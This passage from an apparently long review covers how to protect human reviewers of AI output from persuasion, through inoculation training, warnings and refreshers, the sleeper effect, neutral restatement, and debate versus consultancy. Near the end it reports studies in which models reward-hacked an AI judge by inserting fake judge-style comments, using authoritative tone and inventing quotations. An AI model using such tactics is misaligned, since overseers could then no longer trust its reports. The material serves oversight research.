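It is also unclear why the exercise worked. Participants who did it rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group did, but people with higher ratings were not noticeably harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, and it didn't predict persuasion either. Fan and colleagues conclude that their questionnaires didn't measure whatever made the difference. If reviewers score well on an AI literacy survey after a course, their organisation therefore shouldn't assume that the course has protected them.

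Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the request from a genuine charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, but they also see signs of better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, trained participants offered the charity more than untrained ones (about $72 instead of $63) and offered less in response to the unexplained request ($43 instead of $61). These averages leave out everyone who refused, so the training may have changed who was in each group as well as how much they offered. Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, although they were less likely to choose the hotel it promoted.

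None of the three decisions had a right answer, so the study can't show whether the exercise would help someone judge an AI's work. It does give another reason not to replace human judges with AI. OpenAI had reported that a chatbot making the unexplained request for money succeeded up to 57% of the time against another AI. The request succeeded 32.4% of the time with the untrained people in this study.

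### Practising against a chatbot

In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot built on GPT-4o delivered the training. It pretended to hold mistaken views and led people to refute them in their own words. The attack that followed was a polished five-paragraph essay that misused citations to support false claims, which is closer to what an overseer reads than a headline is.

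Each of the 61 participants took four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. They talked to the chatbot in one lesson, wrote their own refutations in another, read an essay supporting the truth in another, and had no training in the remaining one. They rated their certainty in a true claim on a 15-point scale before the training, after it, and after the attack.

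| Training | Change in certainty during the attack | Change from the start to the end of the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading a supportive essay | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing refutations | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Talking to the chatbot | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The chatbot's strong result in the first column did not hold up in every test. A direct comparison with no training found a significant difference, but the test of all four conditions together did not (p = 0.09). A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics also found no significant difference. In that model, reading did slightly better than the chatbot, though neither clearly beat no training.

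Reading also came out ahead in the second column, which measures change over the whole lesson. People who had simply read a supportive essay ended up closest to where they started, though this difference could also be due to chance. The result goes against McGuire's prediction that supportive arguments protect people less than refutations, but the study is too small to overturn it.

The training covered the same four misconceptions that the essay later used, and the essay came straight afterwards, so the experiment tested claim-based inoculation under favourable conditions. Because the participants' original beliefs were true, the experiment also can't show whether the chatbot would have helped them change their minds when they were wrong.

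### From headlines to an agent's report

None of these experiments tested overseers, whose work differs from judging headlines. A headline is a sentence long, and the manipulation is in its wording. An agent's report may run to several pages, and its one serious fault may be a wrong figure or a missing result. Someone trained on *Bad News* might notice the appeal to "every serious team" in the website message, but nothing in the game would lead them to ask about the ten failing login tests.

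Inoculation also began as a way to protect existing beliefs, but overseers, like the freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues, often have none to protect. Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, argues that training for AI users should instead build skill in deciding whether to accept an answer, check it or pass it to an expert. On this view, students should experience being misled by an AI, because being told that it makes mistakes is not enough. Komissarov reports informally observing that students become more discriminating over a course, but describes the approach as untested and doubts that a 90-second video would be enough.

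Claim-based inoculation may work better for oversight than it has for headlines. An organisation that logs past failures knows which false statements its agents tend to make and can teach reviewers what evidence would expose each one. For the login tests, reviewers would learn to open the list of failures whenever a report gives only a pass rate. This rule would help even when the message is calm and polite. It also makes reviewers look for evidence before they decide, so it is less likely than a list of tricks to make them reject good work.

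Training cases should include plenty of sound answers, some written in an enthusiastic or urgent tone. Otherwise reviewers could learn that such a tone is a reliable sign of error, or that rejection is usually the right choice. Feedback should cover wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals. The organisation can then test reviewers on new cases and calculate d′ and the criterion from both kinds of mistake.

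Technique-based training also overlaps with neutral restatement. If a rewriter has already removed urgency and flattery, reviewers trained to spot them will find nothing and might take that as a sign that the answer is sound. Training them to look for missing evidence would still be useful.

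## How long warnings and inoculation last

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 AI reports a day and one report in a thousand is seriously misleading. On average, the first misleading one will come after 20 working days, about a month after training. Most trials of warnings and inoculation test people within minutes of the intervention.

The recent trials of warnings about AI persuasion also measured only immediate effects. Orchinik and Rand, like DiGiuseppe and Robison, showed people a warning just before a conversation and asked for their opinions just after it, so it is unknown whether a warning given in an induction course would still work two weeks later. The best evidence on duration comes from studies of inoculation among the public and from older research on how people lose track of their reasons for doubting a message.

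### Measuring a fading effect

To measure how long the effect lasts, researchers train people, wait, and then compare them with untrained people who waited just as long. Many participants never come back for the later test. Those who do are probably more diligent than average and may remember the training better. The comparison also becomes unfair if more people drop out of one group than the other.

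Testing can prolong the effect of training. Someone who rates headlines straight after a course has to recall what the course taught, and recalling it strengthens the memory. A study that tests the same people repeatedly can therefore make the effect seem to last longer than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can avoid this by testing a separate group after each delay, so that everyone takes only one test after the training, but they need many more participants.

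### Boosters and memory

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans. In the first, participants read a refutation of a false petition claiming that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. They later read the petition itself and estimated what share of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. In the second, participants played the game *Bad News* and rated the reliability of misleading posts. In the other three, participants watched a short video about emotional language and then rated how manipulative various posts were.

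Some participants also received a booster, a second round of training eight or nine days after the first. The table shows the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations. Each experiment measured something different, so the figures are best compared within a row.

| Training | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster | Dropped out by the last test |
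|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 48% |
| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be due to chance) | No clear effect | No clear effect | 47% |
| 30-second video (fifth experiment) | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 60% |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days and more than 60% in a month. Maertens and colleagues think the effects follow a forgetting curve, with the steepest loss at the start. They suggest the text lasted longer than the game because it dealt with one specific claim. It also stated the scientific consensus, so people could do well on the later test just by remembering that nearly all climate scientists agree.

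In the third and fourth experiments, which used separate groups for each delay, the video's effect was no longer statistically significant within two weeks. In the fifth, it lasted at least 29 days, even without a booster. Everyone in the fifth experiment had rated posts straight after the first video, and Maertens and colleagues suggest that this test acted as a booster. Their conclusion that the effect of video training can last a month may therefore depend on people having taken the test.

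The fifth experiment also compared three boosters. One repeated the original video, one used emotional music and warned about manipulation without explaining how it works, and one explained the technique again without the music or the warning. After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 without a booster, 0.25 with the repeated video, 0.26 with the warning and 0.44 with the explanation. If this holds for reviewers, reminding them that an AI may manipulate them will add very little, and reminding them what to look for will help more.

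Maertens and colleagues argue that memory largely determines how long protection lasts. They gave people a 12-question quiz about the training, and those who remembered more of it also resisted misinformation better. The boosters did not make people feel more motivated to resist. But attentive people may do better on both the quiz and the rating task. Some results also don't fit the theory well. Repeating the video improved quiz scores slightly more than the explanation did (0.33 standard deviations versus 0.27), yet it gave less protection. The booster for *Bad News* improved memory of the game by about half a standard deviation but did not clearly restore the game's effect.

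The evidence for boosters is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. In the text experiment, people who read the refutation twice did better than those who read it once, but the difference could be due to chance. The *Bad News* experiment ended with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so it could have missed a modest lasting benefit.

Drop-out rates differed by less than ten percentage points between groups within each experiment, so the comparisons between them are fairly reliable. But the people who stayed may not be typical. Those who finished the fifth experiment were 53 on average, compared with 46 in the fourth, although the researchers had recruited both samples to match the American population.

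The text and *Bad News* experiments tested people only on misinformation, so their results can't show whether inoculation builds skill or only suspicion. The video experiments also included neutral posts, but they measured the gap between average ratings, which Higham and colleagues consider a poor measure of skill. It is therefore unclear whether skill or suspicion fades first. If skill fades first, reviewers could reject more good work without catching more errors.

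### A 19-second video on Instagram

A field study on Instagram appears to show much longer protection. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation. Its example was an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, the researchers polled users on which manipulation technique a made-up headline used. About 60% of those who had watched the advertisement answered correctly, compared with 38% of a control group, a gain of 21 percentage points. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, a gain of 22 points.

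The poll had only one headline and two possible answers: "fearmongering", which was correct, and "false dilemma", which means presenting two options as if there were no others. Both answers were manipulation techniques, so general suspicion would not have helped anyone choose between them. But because the poll included no harmless headline and no option to say the headline was fine, it couldn't show whether the video had led people to see fearmongering in an honest report of a real danger. It measured whether people could match a technique to its name, which is a small part of judging whether a message is sound.

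The groups may also have differed from the start. Instagram's advertising system doesn't allow true random assignment, so the researchers put users born in April, July or October in the control group. In the other group, they polled only people who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of the users it reached. People willing to watch a video about manipulation may already be better at recognising it. They would keep that advantage five months later even if they had forgotten the video, so it could produce the same steady gap as a lasting effect of the video.

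Fewer than 1% of the people in each group answered the first poll, and the later respondents were probably different people. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge these limits and cite their earlier randomised YouTube study, in which similar videos improved recognition of manipulation techniques by about 5 to 10% within a day. That result is a better guide to the size of the immediate effect, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

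### Rumours before and after an election

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) lost far fewer participants between surveys. They surveyed 5,432 registered American voters shortly before the 2024 presidential election and surveyed 4,385 of them (81%) again one to three weeks later, after the result.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote refutations of rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Some participants read the refutations as articles, while most discussed them with a chatbot that had the same material. A control group received material on other voting topics. Everyone then read two real articles that promoted the rumours.

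The refutations lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10 at first, and by 0.20 points at the later survey. Agreement also fell for rumours on the topic that a participant's refutations had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Confidence that ballots across the country would be counted accurately rose by 0.16 points, but this gain was no longer detectable after the election. By then, the result had changed people's confidence far more than the refutations had, especially among Republicans, whose candidate had won.

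Nearly two thirds of the effect on the targeted rumours therefore lasted until the second survey. But participants had read the rumours soon after the refutations, and the second survey measured only whether their belief in them had stayed lower, without exposing them to a new persuasive message. A reviewer has the harder task of resisting a message that arrives weeks after the training, which the text experiment by Maertens and colleagues tested more directly. The rumours were also all false, so the election experiment can't show whether people would have judged a true report of fraud correctly.

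In a simple analysis, the articles lowered agreement by 0.66 points at first and 0.48 later, compared with 0.29 and 0.16 for the chatbot. Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better and that its effect would last more reliably. Only 624 people were in the article version of the experiment, including its control group, so these differences could be due to chance. Nearly a third of the people assigned to the chatbot also sent fewer than three messages, which probably weakened its average effect. Still, these results give an organisation no reason to pay for a training chatbot in the hope that its effect will last longer than that of an article.

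### When people lose the reason for doubt

A warning about a persuasive message can wear off. Someone reads the message, learns that its source is unreliable, and rejects it. Weeks later, they remember the arguments but not the reason for rejecting them, and the message becomes more convincing than it was at first, an increase psychologists call the sleeper effect.

Researchers first noticed the effect in American soldiers who watched an army propaganda film during the Second World War. The film's influence on their opinions was greater after nine weeks than after five days. Early researchers thought people forgot who had produced a message, but in later experiments many could still name the source. The link between the source and the message may weaken even when people remember both.

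*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets in which researchers measured persuasion at least twice, on average about two and a half weeks apart. The table shows how opinions changed between the two measurements, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people moved towards the message's position.

| Situation | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Message from a credible source | −0.21 |
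| No message | 0.08 (could be due to chance) |
| Message with a reason to doubt it, all cases | 0.08 |
| Reason given before the message | −0.06 to 0.02 |
| Reason given afterwards, readers less able or motivated to think about the message | 0.05 to 0.11 |
| Reason given afterwards, readers more able or motivated | 0.24 to 0.26 |

On average, people who had a reason to doubt the message changed their views no more than people who had read nothing. A clear sleeper effect appeared only when the reason for doubt came after the message and readers had been able and motivated to think about the arguments. Kumkale and Albarracín counted readers as more able or motivated if they saw the message more than once, knew the subject well, or had something at stake. The effect was also larger when the reason for doubt had initially reduced the message's influence more.

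Many overseers meet these conditions. An auditor might closely study an agent's account of an incident, then learn the next day that the agent had invented part of its log. A month later, the auditor may remember the account's explanation more readily than the reason to reject it. A live adviser's notes also arrive after each message. This order should matter little for an immediate decision, but more if the reviewer relies on the conversation later in a long project.

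A notice above the message gives readers the reason for doubt first. When people received it in that order, the message did not become more persuasive over time. However, this finding concerns only the message that came with the warning. It does not show that someone warned once in January will be careful with a different report in March. The studies were also small and unlike oversight. Most participants were students giving opinions, and a typical group that received a reason for doubt had only 27 people.

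*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on warning labels for fake news, points out that people may later see a labelled article elsewhere without its label. Similarly, someone may copy a claim from a discredited AI report into a summary without the correction. An organisation can reduce this risk by attaching the correction to the claim and reopening any decision that relied on the claim, so that nobody has to remember the correction.

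It is hard to say how quickly people lose the connection. Kumkale and Albarracín found no clear relation between the length of the delay and the size of the effect. *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how people respond to retracted information, used a 45-minute delay because its researchers assumed, rather than found, that the effect of a source's credibility would have disappeared by then.

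### Restatement doesn't rely on memory

Neutral restatement doesn't depend on reviewers' memory because the rewriter works on every message. Reviewers see as little flattery and urgency in their sixth month as on their first day. A warning above every message doesn't depend on memory either, but reviewers may stop reading it after seeing it several hundred times.

Reviewers could still change how they use restated text. If it is usually sound, they may come to trust it more and open the original files less often. They would also get less practice at dealing with pressure, which could leave them more exposed to messages that bypass the rewriter. No trial has tested either effect. But in the study by Jain and colleagues, search evidence that helped new raters no longer helped more practised ones, so a benefit seen in the first week may not last.

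An organisation could run the same kind of test as for an adviser, with known right and wrong answers, in the first and sixth months, and record how often reviewers open the original evidence. If reviewers accept more wrong answers and open the evidence less often in the sixth month, they have probably come to trust the restatements too much.

### When to refresh training

No published result supports a fixed interval between refreshers. Maertens and colleagues gave boosters only eight or nine days after the training and stopped measuring after about a month. They did not compare intervals or test a series of boosters. Their participants judged news and climate claims, and reviewers who use a skill every day might retain it better than they did.

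In their results, much of the loss came early, so a sensible first attempt would be to give reviewers a short refresher seven to ten days after training and another after a month. Each should review what evidence to look for and include a few sound and faulty practice cases, because answering test questions seems to strengthen memory.

After that, the organisation can set the interval from its own reviewers' results. One person's results will be too noisy. If a reviewer accepts about half of the wrong answers, a test with 20 wrong answers estimates that rate with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Pooling results from 20 reviewers, each tested on 20 wrong answers, reduces the margin to about 5 points, or somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot. If the team starts accepting more wrong answers, the next refresher should come sooner. If it rejects more right answers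 without catching more errors, more frequent refreshers of the same kind could make things worse, so the organisation should change the training first.

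## Debate: judges facing eloquent models that are wrong

With warnings, training and most forms of restatement, the overseer still sees only one AI's argument. If that argument omits a fact that would refute it, the overseer has to notice the omission unaided. In debate, a second AI argues for a different answer and tries to find what the first left out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

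### How debate and consultancy work

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a typical version of both procedures in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The judge got a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, but couldn't read the story.

In debate, two copies of the same model can read the whole story, and each has to defend one of the answers. In the first round, each writes an argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's. They may quote the story, and software marks every quotation that matches the text exactly, so the judge knows which ones to trust. In the second and third rounds, each replies to what the other has written. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

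In consultancy, one model defends one answer for three rounds, and the judge can ask it questions between rounds. The consultant can write up to 300 words per round, so the judge reads at most 900 words of argument, the same limit as in debate. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

Consultancy is much closer than debate to what most overseers do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that anyone who reviews a single model's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy. The experiments are harsher than ordinary work, though, because the AI in them is wrong half the time, and few organisations would use such an AI.

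An advantage of this design over most trials of warnings is that general suspicion does little to improve a judge's accuracy. A judge who distrusted every consultant and always picked the other answer would be right only 50% of the time, and a judge who distrusted both debaters would have to guess. A large gain in accuracy therefore has to come mostly from judges getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

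### Judges who can't read the story

The human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. AI judges did worse, scoring 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Letting the human judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve their accuracy.

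Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having one model write as many as 16 versions of each argument and another model pick the most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the extra skill helped the side arguing for the right answer more. More persuasive consultants led to less accurate verdicts, because those arguing for the wrong answer improved most.

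If the same is true of people, debate should become more useful as models become more eloquent, while reviewing a single model's argument should become more dangerous. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depended on the marked quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right.

An earlier experiment with human debaters supports the same conclusion. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about the same kind of story. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing instead, the figures were 78% and 80%, which is no real difference.

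GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were still right 87% of the time when it did, compared with only 74% when it defended a right answer. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. AI has now out-persuaded elite human debaters, so the human consultants are probably a better guide to current models than GPT-4 is.

If right and wrong consultants were equally common in the human consultancies, the reported rates imply that judges accepted about 88% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.43 and a lenient criterion of −0.46. Making these judges strict enough to be neutral would raise their accuracy only from 74% to about 76%. Most of debate's ten-point advantage must therefore come from something other than strictness.

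### What misled the judges

Michael and colleagues reviewed every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes of the error. Their percentages imply 25 consultancies and 24 debates. The table lists the most relevant causes, and a session can have more than one.

| What went wrong | Wrong consultancies | Wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
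| The honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| The dishonest side played to a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| The judge relied on superficial behaviour | 8% | 13% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

The last row, which covers two consultancies and two debates, is the most relevant to neutral restatement. Even if restatement had prevented every error in the last two rows, it would have corrected the outcome of at most four of the 25 consultancies and five of the 24 debates. The true share could be higher, because judges and researchers may overlook the influence of style. But missing evidence was a factor in 13 of the wrong consultancies, and restatement would not have supplied it.

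The consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, so they did not hide evidence by saying little. But a consultant with a wrong answer can quote accurately and at length while avoiding the passage that matters, much as the truthful version of GPT-4o did when it promoted conspiracy theories.

Some judges extracted the decisive passage by careful questioning, but that requires knowing what to ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest a method that depends less on the consultant's cooperation. The overseer breaks the claim into small parts, checks some of them against fixed records, and accepts the claim only if enough checks pass, so the verdict doesn't depend on how well the AI argues.

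Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser who has to decide whether a schedule is free of conflicts. Suppose it has 20 requirements and violates one. Checking one requirement at random exposes the problem 5% of the time, and checking ten different ones exposes it half the time. But if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks, ten checks will reject a sound schedule about 18% of the time. More checking therefore catches more errors but also rejects more good work, unless each check is easy enough to do reliably. Zhang and colleagues have tested their approach only in simulations with an AI in place of the human, and many claims don't divide into parts this neatly.

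### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges of the science-fiction stories had no reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had views on the subject. They recruited Americans and others online, 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views, and had them judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in both procedures and could cite reference sources.

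Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 56.0% in the mainstream group but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate's final advantage over consultancy among sceptics, 4.7 points, could be due to chance.

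The consultants were most harmful when they contradicted someone who was right. About half of the people who began with the correct answer abandoned it after meeting a consultant who argued for the wrong one. Based on the published figures, judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. They therefore distinguished right consultants from wrong ones poorly (d′ = 0.67) and were strongly biased toward agreeing (criterion = −0.66). Consultancy also made people with mainstream views considerably more confident when they started out wrong and stayed wrong.

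Rahman and colleagues give a reason to doubt that overseers can protect themselves by forming their own view before they read the AI's argument, because many of these judges had first formed a correct view and were then talked out of it.

### A larger test, with people and AI judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned unfamiliar science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in funding research on them. People chose an answer, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters' advantage over most people was their knowledge of these subjects, not a hidden document they could quote.

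The table shows accuracy before and after the arguments. The AI judges in it received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% (could be due to chance) |
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, debate and majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
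| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (could be due to chance) |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is less impressive than it looks, because the group began unusually low, below the 50% that guessing would score, and so had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The percentages suggest that the debate group had about 90 members, which is too few to clearly rule out chance as the explanation for either its final score above 50% or its lead over consultancy.

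Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is better evidence that debate helped. But a judge who is right 59% of the time after reading both sides is not a reliable overseer, and these judges did far worse than those who could rely on marked quotations from a story.

The AI judges could already answer many of the questions, so debate gave them less new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why most of the leading models barely changed, but not why Gemma, a small open model, lost 25 points. It may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments. When the researchers instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs beforehand, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro made clear gains, while the others made almost none.

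### Panels and voting

The best human results came from combining several people's verdicts. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence helps only if more confident judges are more often right, which was true to some extent after a debate. Among people who reported at least 75% confidence, 74% were correct.

Taking a majority vote among judges can reduce random errors, but it strengthens an error that most of them share. If three judges are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 63% of the time. If a fluent false argument leaves each judge right only 45% of the time, the same calculation gives a majority that is right about 43% of the time.

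The voting results are also less solid than the others, because no panel voted and Carro and colleagues calculated the results by regrouping people from the existing experiments. In the groups that did talk, discussion added nothing to the gain from reading the debate, with accuracy going from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it. An organisation that wants a panel could therefore start by collecting separate verdicts, which is cheaper than holding a meeting.

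Discussion sometimes made AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models without that requirement, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. But those panels also had varied personas, so it's unclear whether the mix of models caused the improvement.

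### When the judge can see the evidence

The experiments with hidden stories may exaggerate how much debate would help an engineer review a change, because the engineer can usually read the code. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with AI judges on nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

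Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, though, debate clearly helped only when an article was hidden from the judge. On the other text questions, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing, and a judge as strong as the debaters became less accurate. Even on the hidden-article questions, judges did best when they were allowed to read the article themselves. An overseer who has time to read the evidence should probably do that before reading arguments about it.

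Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI that defends the answer it favours, as a real assistant would. Judges were much better at noticing that this answer was wrong in a debate than with a consultant, but somewhat worse at accepting it when it was right. An opponent that must always object can lead judges to reject right answers, as an adviser that raises false alarms can. On questions with a hidden article, the AI picked the right answer 88% of the time. Judges therefore had many right answers to reject by mistake, and they were more accurate overall on those questions with a consultant than in a debate.

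*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by letting the opponent agree with the first model. That model wrote a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle. A second copy of it, the critic, decided whether the solution was right and argued for that verdict. A weaker model, which could see the full problem, then judged the solution.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the judges' scores, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, were 7 to 16 points higher than under consultancy. Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones. A defence should have this effect, but few of the trials of warnings or inoculation have shown it.

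In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. Where debate failed, judges tended to stop checking once a critic was present. In one of those pairings, judges did their own checking in 67 to 82% of their correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one. Human reviewers might make the same mistake and assume the critic has already done the checking.

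Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest a test that an organisation could run before adopting debate. The organisation could give the critic and its own reviewers the same answers and see whether the critic catches errors that the reviewers miss. The critic's first message accounted for nearly all the gain, so reviewers may be able to skip the two further rounds of argument.

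### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train models as well as to help people judge them. If a model loses reward whenever an opponent exposes a false claim, making false claims should stop increasing its reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge replaced the human raters, an arrangement called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

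In ordinary RLAIF, the judge read the model's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of favourable votes. In debate, the judge also read a critique, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both roles. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

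Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate. The model learned to write in an authoritative tone, to call problems flawed, and to insert comments written to look like the judge's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near its peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

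However, the critic also learned to use rhetoric. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain a subtle error. With a 150-word limit, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, though the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

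The researchers think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrain it. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Restatement might help here by removing the capitals, bold type and fake comments from the judge, but it would not remove the made-up quotations. Judges can also be fooled without any rhetoric for a rewriter to remove. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that AI judges of mathematics are easy to exploit through reinforcement learning, and that the solutions that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions.

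All of this evidence comes from AI judges working on problems with a definite answer. Nobody has yet shown that debate training protects human raters, or that it works for questions such as whether a summary is fair.

### What an opponent adds

An opponent with access to the evidence can supply what the AI's message leaves out and has a reason to look for it, unlike a rewriter that sees only the message. In the website example, it could report that all ten failing tests check login security, and could respond if the agent then called those tests unimportant. It can also rebut false claims before the overseer decides, and rebuttals of specific claims tend to work better than general warnings. Unlike an adviser that watches for manipulation, it has a reason to challenge honest mistakes too.

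Debate needs a capable opponent. In almost half of the debates Michael and colleagues examined that ended in the wrong verdict, the honest side had failed to use important evidence. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same fact, and their debate will then look thorough but miss the problem.

An opponent also doesn't make judges immune to rhetoric. In the detective-story debates used by Liu and colleagues, adding rhetoric to one side's speeches gained that side 8.6 percentage points. But they left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out a new fallacy or explain the jargon. A live opponent might have reduced the effect, so the gain may be smaller in a real debate.

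### Restating both sides

Rhetoric still works in a debate, so an obvious next step is to restate both sides neutrally before the judge reads them. No one appears to have published a test of this with human judges. The closest approach is to tell judges to ignore presentation and focus on the substance of the arguments, as *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) did with its AI judges. Instructions take less work than rewriting, but the warnings that Cai and colleagues gave their AI judges had almost no effect.

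Restatement should help most when one side is much more eloquent than the other. It would remove one side's jargon and an aggressive critic's shouting, so the judge could compare the evidence. If the honest side usually has better evidence, this should lead to more correct verdicts. The gain is probably small, though, because rhetoric and style rarely explained the wrong verdicts in the debates between people.

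Neutral restatement could also weaken the rebuttal. Suppose one debater argues that a guard was asleep, and the other replies that the rest of the quoted sentence says he was only pretending. A neutral rewrite might report only that the two sides disagree about whether the guard was asleep. That would be accurate, but it would leave out the reason to believe one side over the other. Emphasis can also help judges notice an argument. They missed a clear argument from the honest side in nine of the 24 debates they judged wrongly, and a flatter version might be even easier to miss.

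The danger comes mainly from summarising, since paraphrase alone did not make errors noticeably harder for AI judges to find in Xu and Gao's test. A restated debate should therefore keep every quotation word for word, keep plain statements that a claim is false, and show which claim each rebuttal answers. It should also keep the debaters' word limits, because cutting the text again could remove the explanation of a subtle error.

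Researchers could test this using the debates that Liu and colleagues have released, with and without the added rhetoric. One group would read the rhetorical versions and another would read neutral restatements of them. If restatement works, the 8.6-point shift should shrink. Judging by the uncertainty in the original result, each group would need roughly 650 people for an 80% chance of detecting that the shift had disappeared, and more to detect a partial reduction. Comparing the debates without added rhetoric to restatements of them would show whether restatement makes people worse at finding the culprit when there was little rhetoric to remove.
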